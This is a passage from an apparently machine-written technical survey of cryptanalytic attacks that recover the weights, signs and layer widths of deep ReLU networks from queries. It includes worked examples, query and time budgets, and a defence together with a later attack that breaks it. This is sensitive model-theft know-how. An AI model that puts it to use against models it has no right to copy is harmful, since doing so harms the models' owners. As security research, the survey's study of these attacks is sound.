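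*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the activation. It recovers all the parameters of networks of any fixed depth whose activation is an even power, such as $t^4$. The networks have no biases, and all weights after the first layer are non-negative. Even powers of real numbers are non-negative, but the attacker can pass a negative number to the next layer by taking a complex root. Because the network is a polynomial, its value at a complex input can be computed from its values at several real inputs.

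Tang and colleagues' theorem requires widths to shrink from each layer to the next, the opposite of what Lemma 4 requires. An even power is flat only at zero, so there are no silent regions for a wide second layer to prevent. They instead require that the sum of each neuron's outgoing weights isn't too small, so that every neuron influences the next layer. The number of queries is polynomial in the input dimension, with an exponent that grows roughly as the square of the depth. They note that Rolnick and Körding showed how to reconstruct a deep ReLU network's architecture and weights from the geometry of its kinks, but did not prove that the full procedure is efficient.

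The other limitation Daniely and Granot acknowledge is that their algorithm needs exact outputs. Rounding is a greater problem with two hidden layers than with one. For an 80-40-20-1 network with weights of at most 1, the formulas in their guarantee for slightly perturbed networks give a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-64}$. Algorithm 7 then has to look for kinks within a radius $\delta'$ of about $10^{-130}$, whereas 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about $10^{-16}$ apart.

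The number of queries is a smaller obstacle. The list for this network has up to 860 hyperplanes, so Algorithm 7 may need nearly 740,000 tests, each requiring roughly 80 queries. That is about 60 million queries in the worst case, or 160 times as many as Carlini and colleagues used. Daniely and Granot leave machine-precision queries and outputs to future work.

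## Layer widths, inversion and sign recovery in deeper networks

With three or more hidden layers, the attacker needs the true signs of every hidden layer except the last, because each recovered layer supplies the inputs to the next. To find a layer's signs, the attacker changes that layer's inputs through the network's input and watches the output, so the widths of all the earlier layers matter. The second-layer dimension condition instead concerns whether the change can get from the layer to the output. The earlier widths also limit which weights the attacker can recover, and until 2025 this limit stopped attacks after about three hidden layers.

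### Working backwards through a contractive network

Carlini and colleagues find a hidden neuron's sign with the same test they use for networks with one hidden layer. They step in both directions from a critical point, choosing the steps so that no other neuron in the layer changes.

In a deep network, the attacker has to work backwards to find inputs that do this. They calculate which outputs of the previous layer would give the desired pre-activations, then which outputs of the layer before that would give those outputs, and so on back to the network's input. An input that produces a given hidden vector is called a preimage of that vector.

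As with one hidden layer, the weight vectors in each layer must be linearly independent, so no layer can be wider than the one before it. Non-increasing widths aren't sufficient, even if every weight matrix is invertible, because working backwards through the network may require a ReLU to have output a negative number, which is impossible.

Take a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of two neurons each. The first two layers output

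$$y_1=\sigma(x_1),\quad y_2=\sigma(x_2),\qquad z_1=\sigma(y_1+y_2+1),\quad z_2=\sigma(y_2-y_1-2),$$

and the third layer has the pre-activations

$$r_1=z_1+z_2-2,\qquad r_2=z_1-z_2+1.$$

At $x=(0.5,\,0.5)$, the second layer outputs $z=(2,0)$, so $r_1=0$ and $r_2=3$. To raise $r_1$ by $\varepsilon$ without changing $r_2$, the attacker needs $z=(2+\varepsilon/2,\ \varepsilon/2)$, which is impossible because it requires $y_1=-0.5$. To lower $r_1$ by $\varepsilon$, they need $z_2=-\varepsilon/2$, which is also impossible.

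Moving to another critical point of the same neuron doesn't help. If $z_2 > 0$, then $y_2 > y_1 + 2$, which makes $z_1 > 3$ and $r_1 > 1$. So $z_2$ is zero at every critical point of this neuron, and the attacker can never move $r_1$ separately from $r_2$.

The attacker can check for this problem without any queries by trying to compute the preimages from the layers already recovered. If that fails, Carlini and colleagues use a slower method.

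Around any one input, the recovered layers act as a single matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which the attacker can move the next layer's inputs. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call this number the degrees of freedom. About half of a layer's neurons are inactive at a typical input, so as a rough rule, each layer has to be about half as wide as the one before for the attacker to keep full control of its inputs. The 80-40-20-1 network that Carlini and colleagues recovered halves in width at each layer before the output.

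### Searching every combination of signs

Carlini and colleagues note that almost all interesting networks are expansive in practice. For these, they try all $2^{d}$ combinations of signs in a layer of $d$ neurons, which requires an efficient way to test each guess.

In the last hidden layer, a guess at the neurons' signs fixes the layer's outputs for every input, and least squares shows whether any set of outgoing weights fits the network's outputs. In an earlier layer, testing each guess would require extracting the next layer again with new queries.

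The attacker instead collects critical points of a single neuron in the next layer by following its critical set as it bends from region to region. The neuron's pre-activation is zero at all these points, so its weights $w$ and bias $b$ satisfy $w\cdot h+b=0$, where $h$ is the output of the layer whose signs are in question. One non-zero $w$ and one $b$ satisfy all the equations if the guessed signs are right, but almost certainly no such solution exists if they are wrong. The points must include some on both sides of every neuron in the layer being tested, since otherwise some signs might not affect the test.

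The number of queries grows only linearly with the width, because the attacker reuses the same points for every guess. The obstacle is computation, since a layer of 256 neurons has about $10^{77}$ possible combinations of signs.

### Three polynomial-time replacements

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replace the search with three methods, each suited to different layers.

The system of equations, or SOE, finds all of a layer's signs at once. Around an input $x$, a small step $\Delta$ changes the output by

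$$f(x+\Delta)-f(x)=\sum_k c_k\,p_k(\Delta),$$

where $p_k$ is the change in neuron $k$'s pre-activation and $c_k$ is the neuron's effect on the output. The attacker can compute each $p_k$ up to an unknown factor from the signatures. If neuron $k$ is inactive at $x$, $c_k$ is zero, and an unknown factor in $p_k$ doesn't change that. The attacker takes $d_i$ different steps for a layer of $d_i$ neurons, solves for the $c_k$ and reads off which neurons are inactive.

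The earlier example with two hidden layers shows this. Its first layer has the pre-activations $z_1=x_1+x_2-1$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2+2$. From the origin, a step of $0.1$ along $x_1$ changes the output by $0.1$, and the same step along $x_2$ changes it by $-0.1$. These changes give the equations $c_1+c_2=1$ and $c_1-c_2=-1$, so $c_1=0$ and $c_2=1$. The first neuron is therefore inactive at the origin, so its pre-activation is negative there and $x_1+x_2-1$ has the right sign.

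SOE needs as many independent equations as there are neurons in layer $i$, so the degrees of freedom must be at least $d_i$. In the first two hidden layers, it's enough that the network doesn't widen, because the attacker can invert the first layer and choose an input that activates all its neurons. In later layers, SOE is likely to work only if each layer is about half as wide as the one before.

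The neuron wiggle doesn't need a complete set of equations. At a critical point of neuron $j$, the attacker projects the neuron's signature onto the directions they can still reach. A step along this projection changes neuron $j$ as much as possible and usually changes the other neurons less. Let $S$ be neuron $j$'s contribution to the change in the output and $N$ the combined contribution of the other active neurons. The output moves by $S+N$ on the side where neuron $j$ is active and by $-N$ on the other side. The attacker guesses that neuron $j$ is active on the side where the output moves more.

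This guess is right if $S$ and $N$ have the same sign. If their signs differ, it is right only if $|S|$ is more than twice $|N|$. In the three-hidden-layer network above, a wiggle at a critical point of $r_1$ changes $r_1$ and $r_2$ equally. If their outgoing weights are $1$ and $-1$, the two changes cancel on the active side and the output moves only on the inactive side, so the attacker guesses wrong.

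The attacker therefore repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote. This helps in most layers, because the on/off pattern of the later layers differs between points, which changes each neuron's effect on the output. In the last hidden layer, the outgoing weights are the same at every point, so all 200 tests would give the same wrong answer for $r_1$.

For random weights, Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate the signal-to-noise ratio at about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the layer's width and $d$ the degrees of freedom. With 68 degrees of freedom and 256 neurons, the ratio is 0.52. If $S$ and $N$ were independent and normally distributed in that ratio, one guess would be right about 58% of the time, and a vote over 200 independent points would be right more than 98% of the time.

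Since the ratio falls gradually, the wiggle method has no sharp width limit. It recovered every sign in the first two hidden layers of a 100-200-200-200-10 network, each twice as wide as the input. It may fail if a layer is many times wider than the input or the narrowest hidden layer. Very narrow layers are also a problem, because in few dimensions the weight vectors are further from perpendicular and a wiggle moves several neurons strongly.

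A separate method covers the last hidden layer, where constant outgoing weights are an advantage. The attacker can measure each outgoing weight $c_k$ by a second difference without knowing the neuron's sign. If $e_k$ is the pre-activation computed from the recovered signature, the neuron contributes $c_k\,\sigma(e_k)$ when the sign is right and $c_k\,\sigma(-e_k)$ when it is wrong. With $s_k=1$ for a right sign and $s_k=0$ for a wrong one,

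$$f(x)=b+\sum_k c_k\bigl[s_k\,\sigma(e_k)+(1-s_k)\,\sigma(-e_k)\bigr].$$

This is linear in the unknowns $s_k$ and $b$, so the attacker can solve for them from the outputs at random inputs.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues state no width condition for this method, but the equations imply one. Because $\sigma(e_k)-\sigma(-e_k)=e_k$, the coefficient of $s_k$ is $c_k e_k$, an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. With a single network output, the linear equations can determine all the signs only if the last hidden layer is no wider than the layer before it. With more outputs, the last hidden layer can be wider, because each output adds equations for the same signs. As with one hidden layer, an attacker who only wants to reproduce the function doesn't need these signs.

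| Method | Width condition | Cost for a layer of $d$ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Preimages | Widths fall by about half per layer | Polynomial |
| Search over signs | None | $2^{d}$ guesses |
| SOE | At least $d$ degrees of freedom | $d+1$ queries |
| Neuron wiggle | No sharp limit; less reliable after a large expansion or in very narrow layers | $600d$ queries with 200 points per neuron |
| Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer only; with one output, no wider than the layer before | $4d+1$ queries |

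### The CIFAR-10 network

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested these methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten outputs and about 1.25 million parameters. No layer is wider than the one before it, but the network is far from sufficiently contractive. At random inputs, the rank averages 127 after the first layer, 80 after the second and 71 after the third, and then stays at 68. The rank levels off because each weight matrix mixes the remaining directions, so the next ReLU preserves most of them.

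SOE recovered all the signs in the first two layers in about 16 seconds per layer, and the last-layer method recovered those in the eighth layer in about 189 seconds. The wiggle method, used on layers three to seven, took about 234 seconds per neuron. It got three signs wrong, all in the seventh layer and all with nearly even votes.

Recovering all 2,048 signs would take an estimated 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, assuming four minutes per layer and one core for each neuron. Without parallel computing, the wiggle alone would take about 83 hours for its five layers.

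The 32 minutes also covers only sign recovery. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had the correct signature of every neuron, and they didn't run signature recovery on this network. A full attack would also need the layer widths, which the signature method assumes are known.

### Neurons that stay ambiguous

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, put the signature and sign steps into one program and timed them together. Sign recovery took a tiny share of the running time, as little as 0.002% for larger networks. Their changes made sign recovery up to 14.8 times faster, but the whole attack only about 1.2 times faster. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, the running time fell from at least 150 minutes to 98.

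Much of the speed-up came from using about 15 critical points per neuron instead of 200. Foerster and colleagues found that the vote settles after about ten points, and that in many networks using more than 25 does not increase the number of correct signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected more points to correct the remaining errors.

The cause seems to be neurons with similar weights in the same layer. A wiggle aimed at one of them also moves its neighbours at every critical point, so the noise doesn't average out. Foerster and colleagues tested this by altering the weights of two hard neurons. The vote gave the right sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron away from its neighbours, but was just as confident in the wrong sign when they moved it closer. The 98% estimate above treats the critical points as independent, so it fails for these neurons.

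The attack falls back on exhaustive search for neurons whose signs it recovers with low confidence, which again takes exponential time if there are many of them. These signs must be correct because one wrong sign usually makes signature recovery fail in the next layer.

### Partial signatures and missing equations

Inactive neurons complicate signature recovery in deeper layers. At a critical point, the second difference reveals only the weights from previous-layer neurons that are active there. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so its weight has no effect and the attacker recovers a partial signature.

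Carlini and colleagues merge partial signatures from several critical points. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights $(2,4,-1,3)$. If only the first three previous-layer neurons are active at one critical point, the attacker learns $(1,\,2,\,-0.5,\,?)$. If only the last three are active at another, the attacker learns $(?,\,1,\,-0.25,\,0.75)$. The second and third entries have the same ratio in both vectors, so the two points probably belong to the same neuron. Doubling the second vector and merging gives $(1,\,2,\,-0.5,\,1.5)$.

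Merging assumes that each partial signature is correct. Recovering a partial signature correctly requires as many independent equations as there are active neurons in the previous layer, which can be impossible if an earlier layer has fewer active neurons. If two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second, the attacker can move the three second-layer outputs in only two independent directions. The equations for a third-layer neuron then have infinitely many solutions, and if a solver returns one of them, the signature will be wrong.

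Equal widths don't prevent this, because the number of active neurons varies from layer to layer and the rank cannot rise again after it drops. In the CIFAR-10 network, if half of the third layer were active, a fourth-layer neuron would have about 128 unknown weights and only about 71 independent equations.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. In the fourth layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a system with a unique solution, and the share was even lower in deeper layers. One earlier hard-label attack recovered a fourth layer, but Liu and colleagues point out that this layer was very contractive, so the problem didn't arise.

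### Combining incomplete solutions

Liu and colleagues keep the whole set of solutions from each critical point instead of picking one solution. The neuron's true weights, up to scale, belong to the solution sets of all its critical points. Intersecting two of these sets narrows the possibilities, often to one.

The attacker doesn't know in advance whether two critical points belong to the same neuron, so the intersection must also test this. If the first set has $k$ free directions and the second has $m$, matching them involves $1+k+m$ unknowns, including the relative scale. Each previous-layer neuron active at both points supplies one equation. Liu and colleagues accept a match only if there are more equations than unknowns. With one free direction on each side, three shared neurons give three equations in three unknowns, which generally have a solution even if the points belong to different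 neurons. With four shared neurons, a solution is very unlikely unless the points belong to the same neuron.

For the network with layers of eight neurons, this made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

An attacker can also mistake a deeper neuron for one in the target layer. Carlini and colleagues rely on repeated signatures to recognise the target layer. But a deeper neuron's signature also repeats if the layers in between have the same on/off pattern at two of its critical points, because those layers then act as the same fixed matrix at both.

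Liu and colleagues remove some of these points by checking for missing kinks at about 100 places along the recovered hyperplane, much as Daniely and Granot do to separate two layers. They then discard groups that contain few critical points, leave many weights missing or match many points already identified as belonging to deeper layers.

Accidental agreement is common in narrow layers because they have few on/off patterns. In a wider network, with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, only three of the 189 groups found for the fourth layer came from deeper layers, and those three were among the smallest. But intersections become slow to compute in wide layers, and the time required grows much faster than the time needed to find critical points.

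### Signs without exhaustive search

Liu and colleagues recover the signs by combining SOE with the neuron wiggle. SOE fails in deep layers because it has more unknowns than equations. The attacker can reduce the unknowns by choosing an input $x$ at which many neurons are inactive. The wiggle then identifies the inactive neurons with the clearest votes. Each of these has $c_k=0$, so its unknown drops out of the equations. With 256 neurons and 80 independent equations, the attacker needs to identify 176 inactive neurons, and SOE then recovers the other 80 signs.

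They also increase the number of equations. The $c_k$ depend only on which neurons are active in the target layer and after it, so the attacker can combine measurements from neighbouring regions that differ only in earlier layers. In some layers this gives a complete system, so the attacker doesn't need the wiggle.

In the digit classifier with eight-neuron layers, the wiggle alone got every sign right in only two of the seven layers after the first, while the combined method did so in all seven. On the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, the wiggle alone made 15 errors, with fewer critical points than in the original experiment, and the combined method made none. Both comparisons assume the attacker has recovered all earlier layers correctly.

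### How deep the complete attack goes

Foerster and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours they had recovered only six neurons in the fourth layer, and they recovered none in a separate attempt on the eighth, even though they assumed perfect knowledge of the preceding layers. Under the same assumption, Liu and colleagues later recovered at least 93% of the weights that matter in each layer after the third.

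A weight matters in this count, or is effective, if it can influence the output somewhere in the region the attacker searches, here a box extending 1,000 units from the origin in each coordinate. Coverage is the share of that box where no missing weight has any influence. The complete attack, in which errors carry over from layer to layer, gave these results:

| Network | Hidden layers recovered | Effective weights, worst recovered layer | Coverage | Time | Queries |
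|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, eight layers of 8, one output | 8 | 85.4% | 74.8% | 1 h 47 min | About 300 million |
| 3,072 inputs, eight layers of 8, ten outputs | 8 | 90.3% | 73.5% | 19 h 31 min | About 930 million |
| 784 inputs, eight layers of 16, one output | 6 | 89.6% | – | – | – |

On the first network, the extracted copy's output had a relative error of at most $3\times10^{-5}$ on 75% of the box. The attack on the third network stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of 16 signatures, and those were too imprecise for it to continue.

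This is a large advance in depth, from three hidden layers to eight, but the hidden layers are only eight neurons wide. The first network has 6,793 parameters, so the attack took more than 40,000 queries per parameter, compared with about thirty per weight for the 784-128-1 network of 2020. Liu and colleagues report recovering 99.7% of the first network's effective weights. About 93% of its weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, so coverage is a better measure of success.

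Some gaps in coverage come from weights that the method can't recover with any number of queries. In the earlier example with three hidden layers, the weight from $z_2$ to $r_1$ is one of these, because $z_2$ is zero at every critical point of $r_1$. The weight still affects $r_1$ at $x=(0,3)$, where both neurons are active. Liu and colleagues found eight such weights in the first network and none in the third. When they attacked each layer separately with twice as many critical points, coverage of the first network barely changed, from 74.1% to 74.8%, while coverage of the third rose from 71.4% to 79.5%.

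Rounding error remains the main limit on the complete attack. Liu and colleagues reduce it by rescaling the recovered neurons before solving each system and by avoiding critical points where the slope hardly changes. Rescaling made partial signatures in the third layer of one network about ten times more precise.

### Using all the outputs at once

Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, also address precision by using all of the network's outputs instead of one. When an input crosses a first-layer neuron's hyperplane, the slopes of all the outputs change by multiples of the same weight vector. Each output therefore gives a separate noisy measurement of the same signature. A singular value decomposition combines these measurements into one estimate by finding the direction they share. This requires no extra queries, because each query already returns all the outputs.

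Abad and colleagues' method doesn't relax any width condition. In deeper layers, they still get partial signatures and systems with too few equations, which they merge and intersect as before. Their experiments use networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. In these networks, the gain in precision is clearest in 32-bit arithmetic.

An attacker who sees all the outputs learns more than one who sees a single output, because when a neuron in the last hidden layer switches on or off, the outputs change in proportion to the neuron's outgoing weights. This suggests recovering layers from the back of the network as well as the front, but the attacker would still lack the output biases and the signs. Even with known biases, the sign method that Abad and colleagues describe needs the last weight matrix to have linearly independent columns, so the last hidden layer could have no more neurons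 than the network has outputs, or at most ten for a ten-class classifier.

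## Recovering depth and layer widths when the architecture is unknown

The attacks on networks with three or more hidden layers start from a list of layer widths, but most of their computation doesn't use it. An attacker can compute a neuron's signature without knowing how many other neurons share its layer. Without the list, though, the attacker can't easily tell when they have recovered every neuron in a layer or when no hidden layers remain.

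With one hidden layer, counting the kinks on a line was enough. In a deeper network, the kinks on a line come from every layer, and a neuron beyond the first layer can produce several of them or none. The attacker has to sort the kinks by neuron and layer before counting.

### Bends show the order of the layers

Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that a neuron's critical set, which they call its boundary, bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. So where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the neuron in the later layer, and if neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. An attacker who has mapped the boundaries can therefore work out the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

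The attacker can also recover the weights from the bends. In the earlier example with two inputs, the first layer has the pre-activations $z_1=x_1+x_2-1$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2+2$, and one second-layer neuron has the pre-activation $y_1+2y_2-9$. The attacker finds this neuron's boundary at $(2,0)$ and follows it in both directions.

| Part of the boundary | Equation |
|---|---|
| Around $(2,0)$ | $3x_1-x_2-6=0$ |
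| Beyond $(4,6)$, where it crosses $z_2=0$ | $x_1+x_2-10=0$ |
| Beyond $(1.75,-0.75)$, where it crosses $z_1=0$ | $2x_1-2x_2-5=0$ |

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $2x_1-2x_2+4$, which is $2z_2$, so the weight from the second neuron is 2. Subtracting the third from the first leaves $x_1+x_2-1$, which is $z_1$, so the other weight is 1. (The attacker knows each equation only up to a factor, but only one factor makes the difference a multiple of the hyperplane being crossed.)

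The same equations determine the first layer's signs. Around $(2,0)$, the left-hand side must equal the sum of the active neurons' contributions plus a constant. If both neurons are active, their contributions sum to $z_1+2z_2=3x_1-x_2+3$, which matches $3x_1-x_2-6$ if the constant is $-9$. Neither $z_1$ alone nor $2z_2$ alone matches for any constant, so both neurons are active there, and the second-layer neuron's bias is $-9$. Each additional second-layer neuron adds equations for the same signs, so in principle this method works even if the first layer is wider than the input.

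### Which boundaries have to intersect

Rolnick and Kording's theorem recovers the architecture and every hidden layer's weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling, for all but a measure-zero set of the networks that meet its conditions:

- Neighbouring regions compute different linear functions, so that every boundary is visible in the output.
- Each neuron's boundary is in one piece.
- The boundaries of any two neurons with a weight between them intersect.

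In a fully connected network, the last condition applies to every pair of neurons in consecutive layers. If the boundaries of two such neurons never meet, there is no bend for measuring the weight between them. Sometimes no method could measure it, as with the hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues describe. In other cases the weight can affect the output, but the method still misses it.

Zhang and Bölcskei's example of a function with two possible depths violates the condition. In $\sigma(1-\sigma(1-x))$, the boundaries are the points $x=1$ and $x=0$, which don't meet.

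For random weights, we can calculate how often the condition fails between the first two layers. Suppose $d_1\le d_0$ and every second-layer weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative. On the hyperplane of one first-layer neuron, the other $d_1-1$ outputs can take any non-negative values. A second-layer neuron's pre-activation stays nonzero there only if the neuron's bias and its weights from those other neurons all have the same sign, which has probability $2^{1-d_1}$. That is one weight in 16 for a first layer of five neurons and one in 512 for a first layer of ten. The condition almost never fails in wide random layers, but an intersection that exists can still be too small or too far away to find.

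### What the method recovered in practice

To find the first layer, Rolnick and Kording search for kinks along long line segments far from the origin, where the boundaries are further apart. They fit a hyperplane to the boundary around each kink, then check distant points on that hyperplane for further kinks, much as Algorithm 7 of Daniely and Granot does. The hyperplanes that pass this check belong to the first layer. For each later layer, they follow the remaining boundaries from one crossing to the next.

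The algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Some networks had random weights, and others had been trained on handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. In the second layer, the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights but estimated the others correctly.

These experiments are weaker evidence that an attacker can recover unknown widths than the theorem suggests. In the first-layer tests, the search ended once it had found the desired number of neurons, so the tests didn't show whether an attacker could tell when to stop without knowing that number. The second-layer tests did count neurons, but the first layer in those networks had only ten.

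Rolnick and Kording's method also needed many queries. In a comparison by Carlini and colleagues, it used $2^{22}$ queries (about four million) on a 10-10-10-1 network, 64 times as many as their own attack, and its largest weight error was $2^{-12}$. On a 10-20-20-1 network, it used $2^{25}$ queries and failed in all ten attempts.

Rolnick and Kording expect their method to work, with slight changes, on networks whose connections skip layers. The attacker would have to consider a weight between any two layers and work backwards, because a bend would depend on every path between the two neurons. They also say an owner could defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

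### Counting repeated signatures

Carlini and colleagues separate the layers without following any boundary. They keep only the signatures that repeat, since points from deeper layers usually give signatures that match no others. They assume a known architecture, but their procedure can also find a layer's width by counting the groups of matching signatures, since each group corresponds to one neuron. The attacker then peels off the layer and repeats the procedure on the next one.

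An attacker who has recovered some layers can also test whether more remain by calculating where the recovered layers' kinks fall on any new line. Carlini and colleagues use the same calculation to save queries, since they don't need to search for kinks whose positions they already know. Any kink on the line that the calculation didn't predict comes from a deeper layer or from a neuron the attacker missed. If there are no such kinks, and an affine function of the last recovered layer's outputs predicts the network's output on fresh inputs, no hidden layers remain.

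Computing a signature at every candidate point wastes computation, because most candidates belong to other layers. In *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, Duan and Tang (2026) pick out the first layer's points before computing signatures, by searching along three parallel lines in one plane. A first-layer hyperplane cuts the plane in a straight line, so its crossings with the three search lines are collinear.

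In the example with two inputs, the lines $x_2=0$, $x_2=9$ and $x_2=18$ meet the hyperplane $z_1=0$ at $x_1=1$, $-8$ and $-17$, which are evenly spaced. The same lines meet the second-layer neuron's boundary at $x_1=2$, $1$ and $-8$, which are unevenly spaced because the boundary bends between the first two lines. A deeper boundary can still pass this test if it does not bend between the lines.

### How many critical points are enough

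The attacker needs at least two critical points for every neuron, because a single point can't form a group. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a coupon-collector problem. They argue that if each critical point is equally likely to belong to any of the network's $N$ hidden neurons, far more than $N\log N$ points will include at least two from each neuron.

The words "far more" matter here. A network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons has $N=64$, and $N\ln N$ is 266.

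| Critical points collected | Expected number of neurons seen fewer than twice |
|---|---|
| 266 | 5.1 |
| 434 | 0.54 |
| 720 | 0.009 |

An attacker needs 304 points on average to see every neuron once and 434 to see every neuron twice. To be 99% sure of having seen each one twice, the attacker needs about 720, or eleven per neuron. An attacker who knows the widths can skip this calculation and search until all eight groups in a layer have appeared.

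In the first layer, repeats appear sooner than the calculation implies because a long enough line crosses every first-layer hyperplane once, so the points on it aren't independent draws. Rolnick and Kording estimate that about $\log d_1$ lines are enough for the first layer. The number of kinks on each line is proportional to $N$, and each kink takes about $d_0$ queries to measure, so the total grows as $d_0\,N\log d_1$. In deeper layers, a long line isn't guaranteed to cross every neuron's boundary. The boundary can even be a closed surface around a small part of the input space, which random lines will usually miss.

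### Neurons that rarely or never switch

Suppose one of the 64 neurons has a hundredth of the average neuron's share of critical points. The attacker then needs 12,800 points on average to see it twice. After 720 points, there is about a 0.6% chance that it has appeared at least twice and about a 10% chance that it has appeared exactly once. A single appearance doesn't help much, because a point whose signature matches no other looks just like a point from a deeper layer.

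Group sizes partly indicate whether the attacker has found every neuron. If every group has about eleven members, the attacker has probably found all the neurons that switch about as often as those already found, but may still have missed neurons that switch much less often.

In an extreme case, Biswas and colleagues searched their largest synthetic network eight times, with privileged access to gradients and hidden activations, and recovered no neurons in its deepest hidden layer when the activation was ReLU. With Leaky ReLU, they recovered between 51 and 57. An attacker would have had no groups from which to infer the width of that ReLU layer.

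A neuron beyond the first layer never receives negative inputs, so it is always active if its weights and bias are all positive, and always inactive if they are all negative. With eight inputs and random signs, each case has probability 1/512. In the network with eight layers of eight, 56 neurons lie beyond the first layer, so about one such network in five has at least one neuron that never switches between active and inactive. In layers of 256 random neurons, this practically never happens.

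The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive. A neuron that is always active passes on an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, and the attacker has to add that function to the copy as a direct connection that skips the layer. In either case, knowing the true width can mislead the attacker. For example, an attacker determined to find all eight neurons in a layer will keep searching for one that has no kink.

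### What a missed neuron does to the next layer

Suppose the attacker in the two-input example has found only the first neuron of the first layer and believes the layer is complete. At $(2,0)$, the second-layer neuron's pre-activation changes in proportion to $(3,-1)$, while the only hidden output the attacker knows about, $y_1$, changes in proportion to $(1,1)$. No weight on $y_1$ can produce $(3,-1)$, and the best fit leaves a remainder of $(2,-2)$.

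The missed neuron is inactive at $(1,9)$, which is on another part of the same boundary. The pre-activation there changes in proportion to $(1,1)$, so the equations fit perfectly and the attacker recovers a signature that looks complete but has only one of the true neuron's two weights.

Signatures are generally correct only where the missed neuron is inactive. The correct ones still form groups, so the attacker can count the next layer's neurons and continue. But each signature lacks the weight for the missed neuron, and nothing in the signature reveals this. At inputs where the missed neuron is active, all the layers after the next one therefore receive wrong inputs, and the copy gives wrong outputs.

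The remainder at $(2,0)$ shows that the attacker missed a neuron, and it helps identify that neuron because it is a multiple of the neuron's weight vector, $(1,-1)$. It points exactly that way only because the two first-layer weight vectors are perpendicular. But the attacker gets a remainder only if there are more independent equations than unknown weights. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues found that deep in a network there are often fewer independent equations than unknowns, in which case some set of weights fits the equations even though a neuron is missing.

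Rolnick and Kording's algorithm, which follows boundaries, can make a different error: overestimating the depth when it misses a neuron. The algorithm assigns a neuron to a deeper layer if its boundary bends before reaching the next known boundary. A missed neuron causes such bends, so the algorithm can place the neurons after it one layer too deep.

### Whether width recovery is settled

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) states that the unknown architecture of a fully connected network is only a list of layer dimensions and that "its recovery is settled", citing four works for the claim. The paper is about convolutional networks and leaves the fully connected layers at the end of such a network to existing methods.

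Rolnick and Kording's paper and Daniely and Granot's both prove that an attacker can recover the layer widths, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent recovery in principle. Daniely and Granot's proof covers at most two hidden layers and requires exact outputs. Rolnick and Kording's proof covers any depth, but their experiments go no further than the second layer.

For deep networks in practice, the claim therefore depends on the other two papers. One describes the 2024 attack that works from labels. The other, from the same month, is *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks without Known Architecture Assumption* by Shen, Chen and colleagues, the only one of the four with the problem in its title.

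Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the architecture of every layer in their test networks exactly. These networks included a variant of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, though this variant is still shallow, with two fully connected hidden layers after its convolutional ones.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues assumed a known architecture, but their results on deeper networks suggest that counting recovered neurons can underestimate a layer's width. When their complete attack stopped at 12 of the 16 signatures in a seventh layer, they knew that four were missing. An attacker who didn't know the width would have had to work that out, or else record a width of 12 and continue. In their wider network, counting the groups for the fourth layer would have given a width of 189 instead of 256. More critical points might have closed the gap, but the attacker couldn't have known from the count alone that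 there was one.

The mathematics seems settled for networks that meet the theorems' conditions. In a deep network, finding the width is at least as hard as finding every neuron that affects the output, and the attacks on deep networks don't yet do that reliably.

### Making neurons hard to tell apart

Grouping signatures works only if the attacker can tell one neuron from another. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to take that away, in what they present as the first defence against parameter-recovery attacks. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective:

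$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs over selected pairs of neurons in one layer. Training then pulls the weight vectors of each pair together. The finished network runs exactly as before, so the defence adds no cost when customers use it. Protecting the first layer may be enough, since the attacks need that layer before they can reach any other.

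The only downside for the owner, if there is one, is lower accuracy. A stronger penalty, or one that covers more pairs of neurons, leaves training less freedom to fit the task. In the limit, the neurons in a pair have identical weights and biases, so a single neuron could replace them.

The defense assumed that similar neurons would switch on and off together, so a small step across one neuron's boundary would also cross another's, and the second difference would mix their weights. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. In a release from their university, NC State (2025), Aysu predicted that people would eventually find a way around such measures.

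About a year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, first checked whether the neurons switch together. They took six of the published protected networks, all digit classifiers with 784 inputs, and stepped away from each critical point in 1,571 directions. With steps of $10^{-4.5}$ or less, no step crossed two first-layer boundaries. With steps of $10^{-4}$, 15 out of 301,632 did so in one network and none did in the other five. Two hyperplanes with similar directions can still lie well apart, so a small enough step crosses only one of them.

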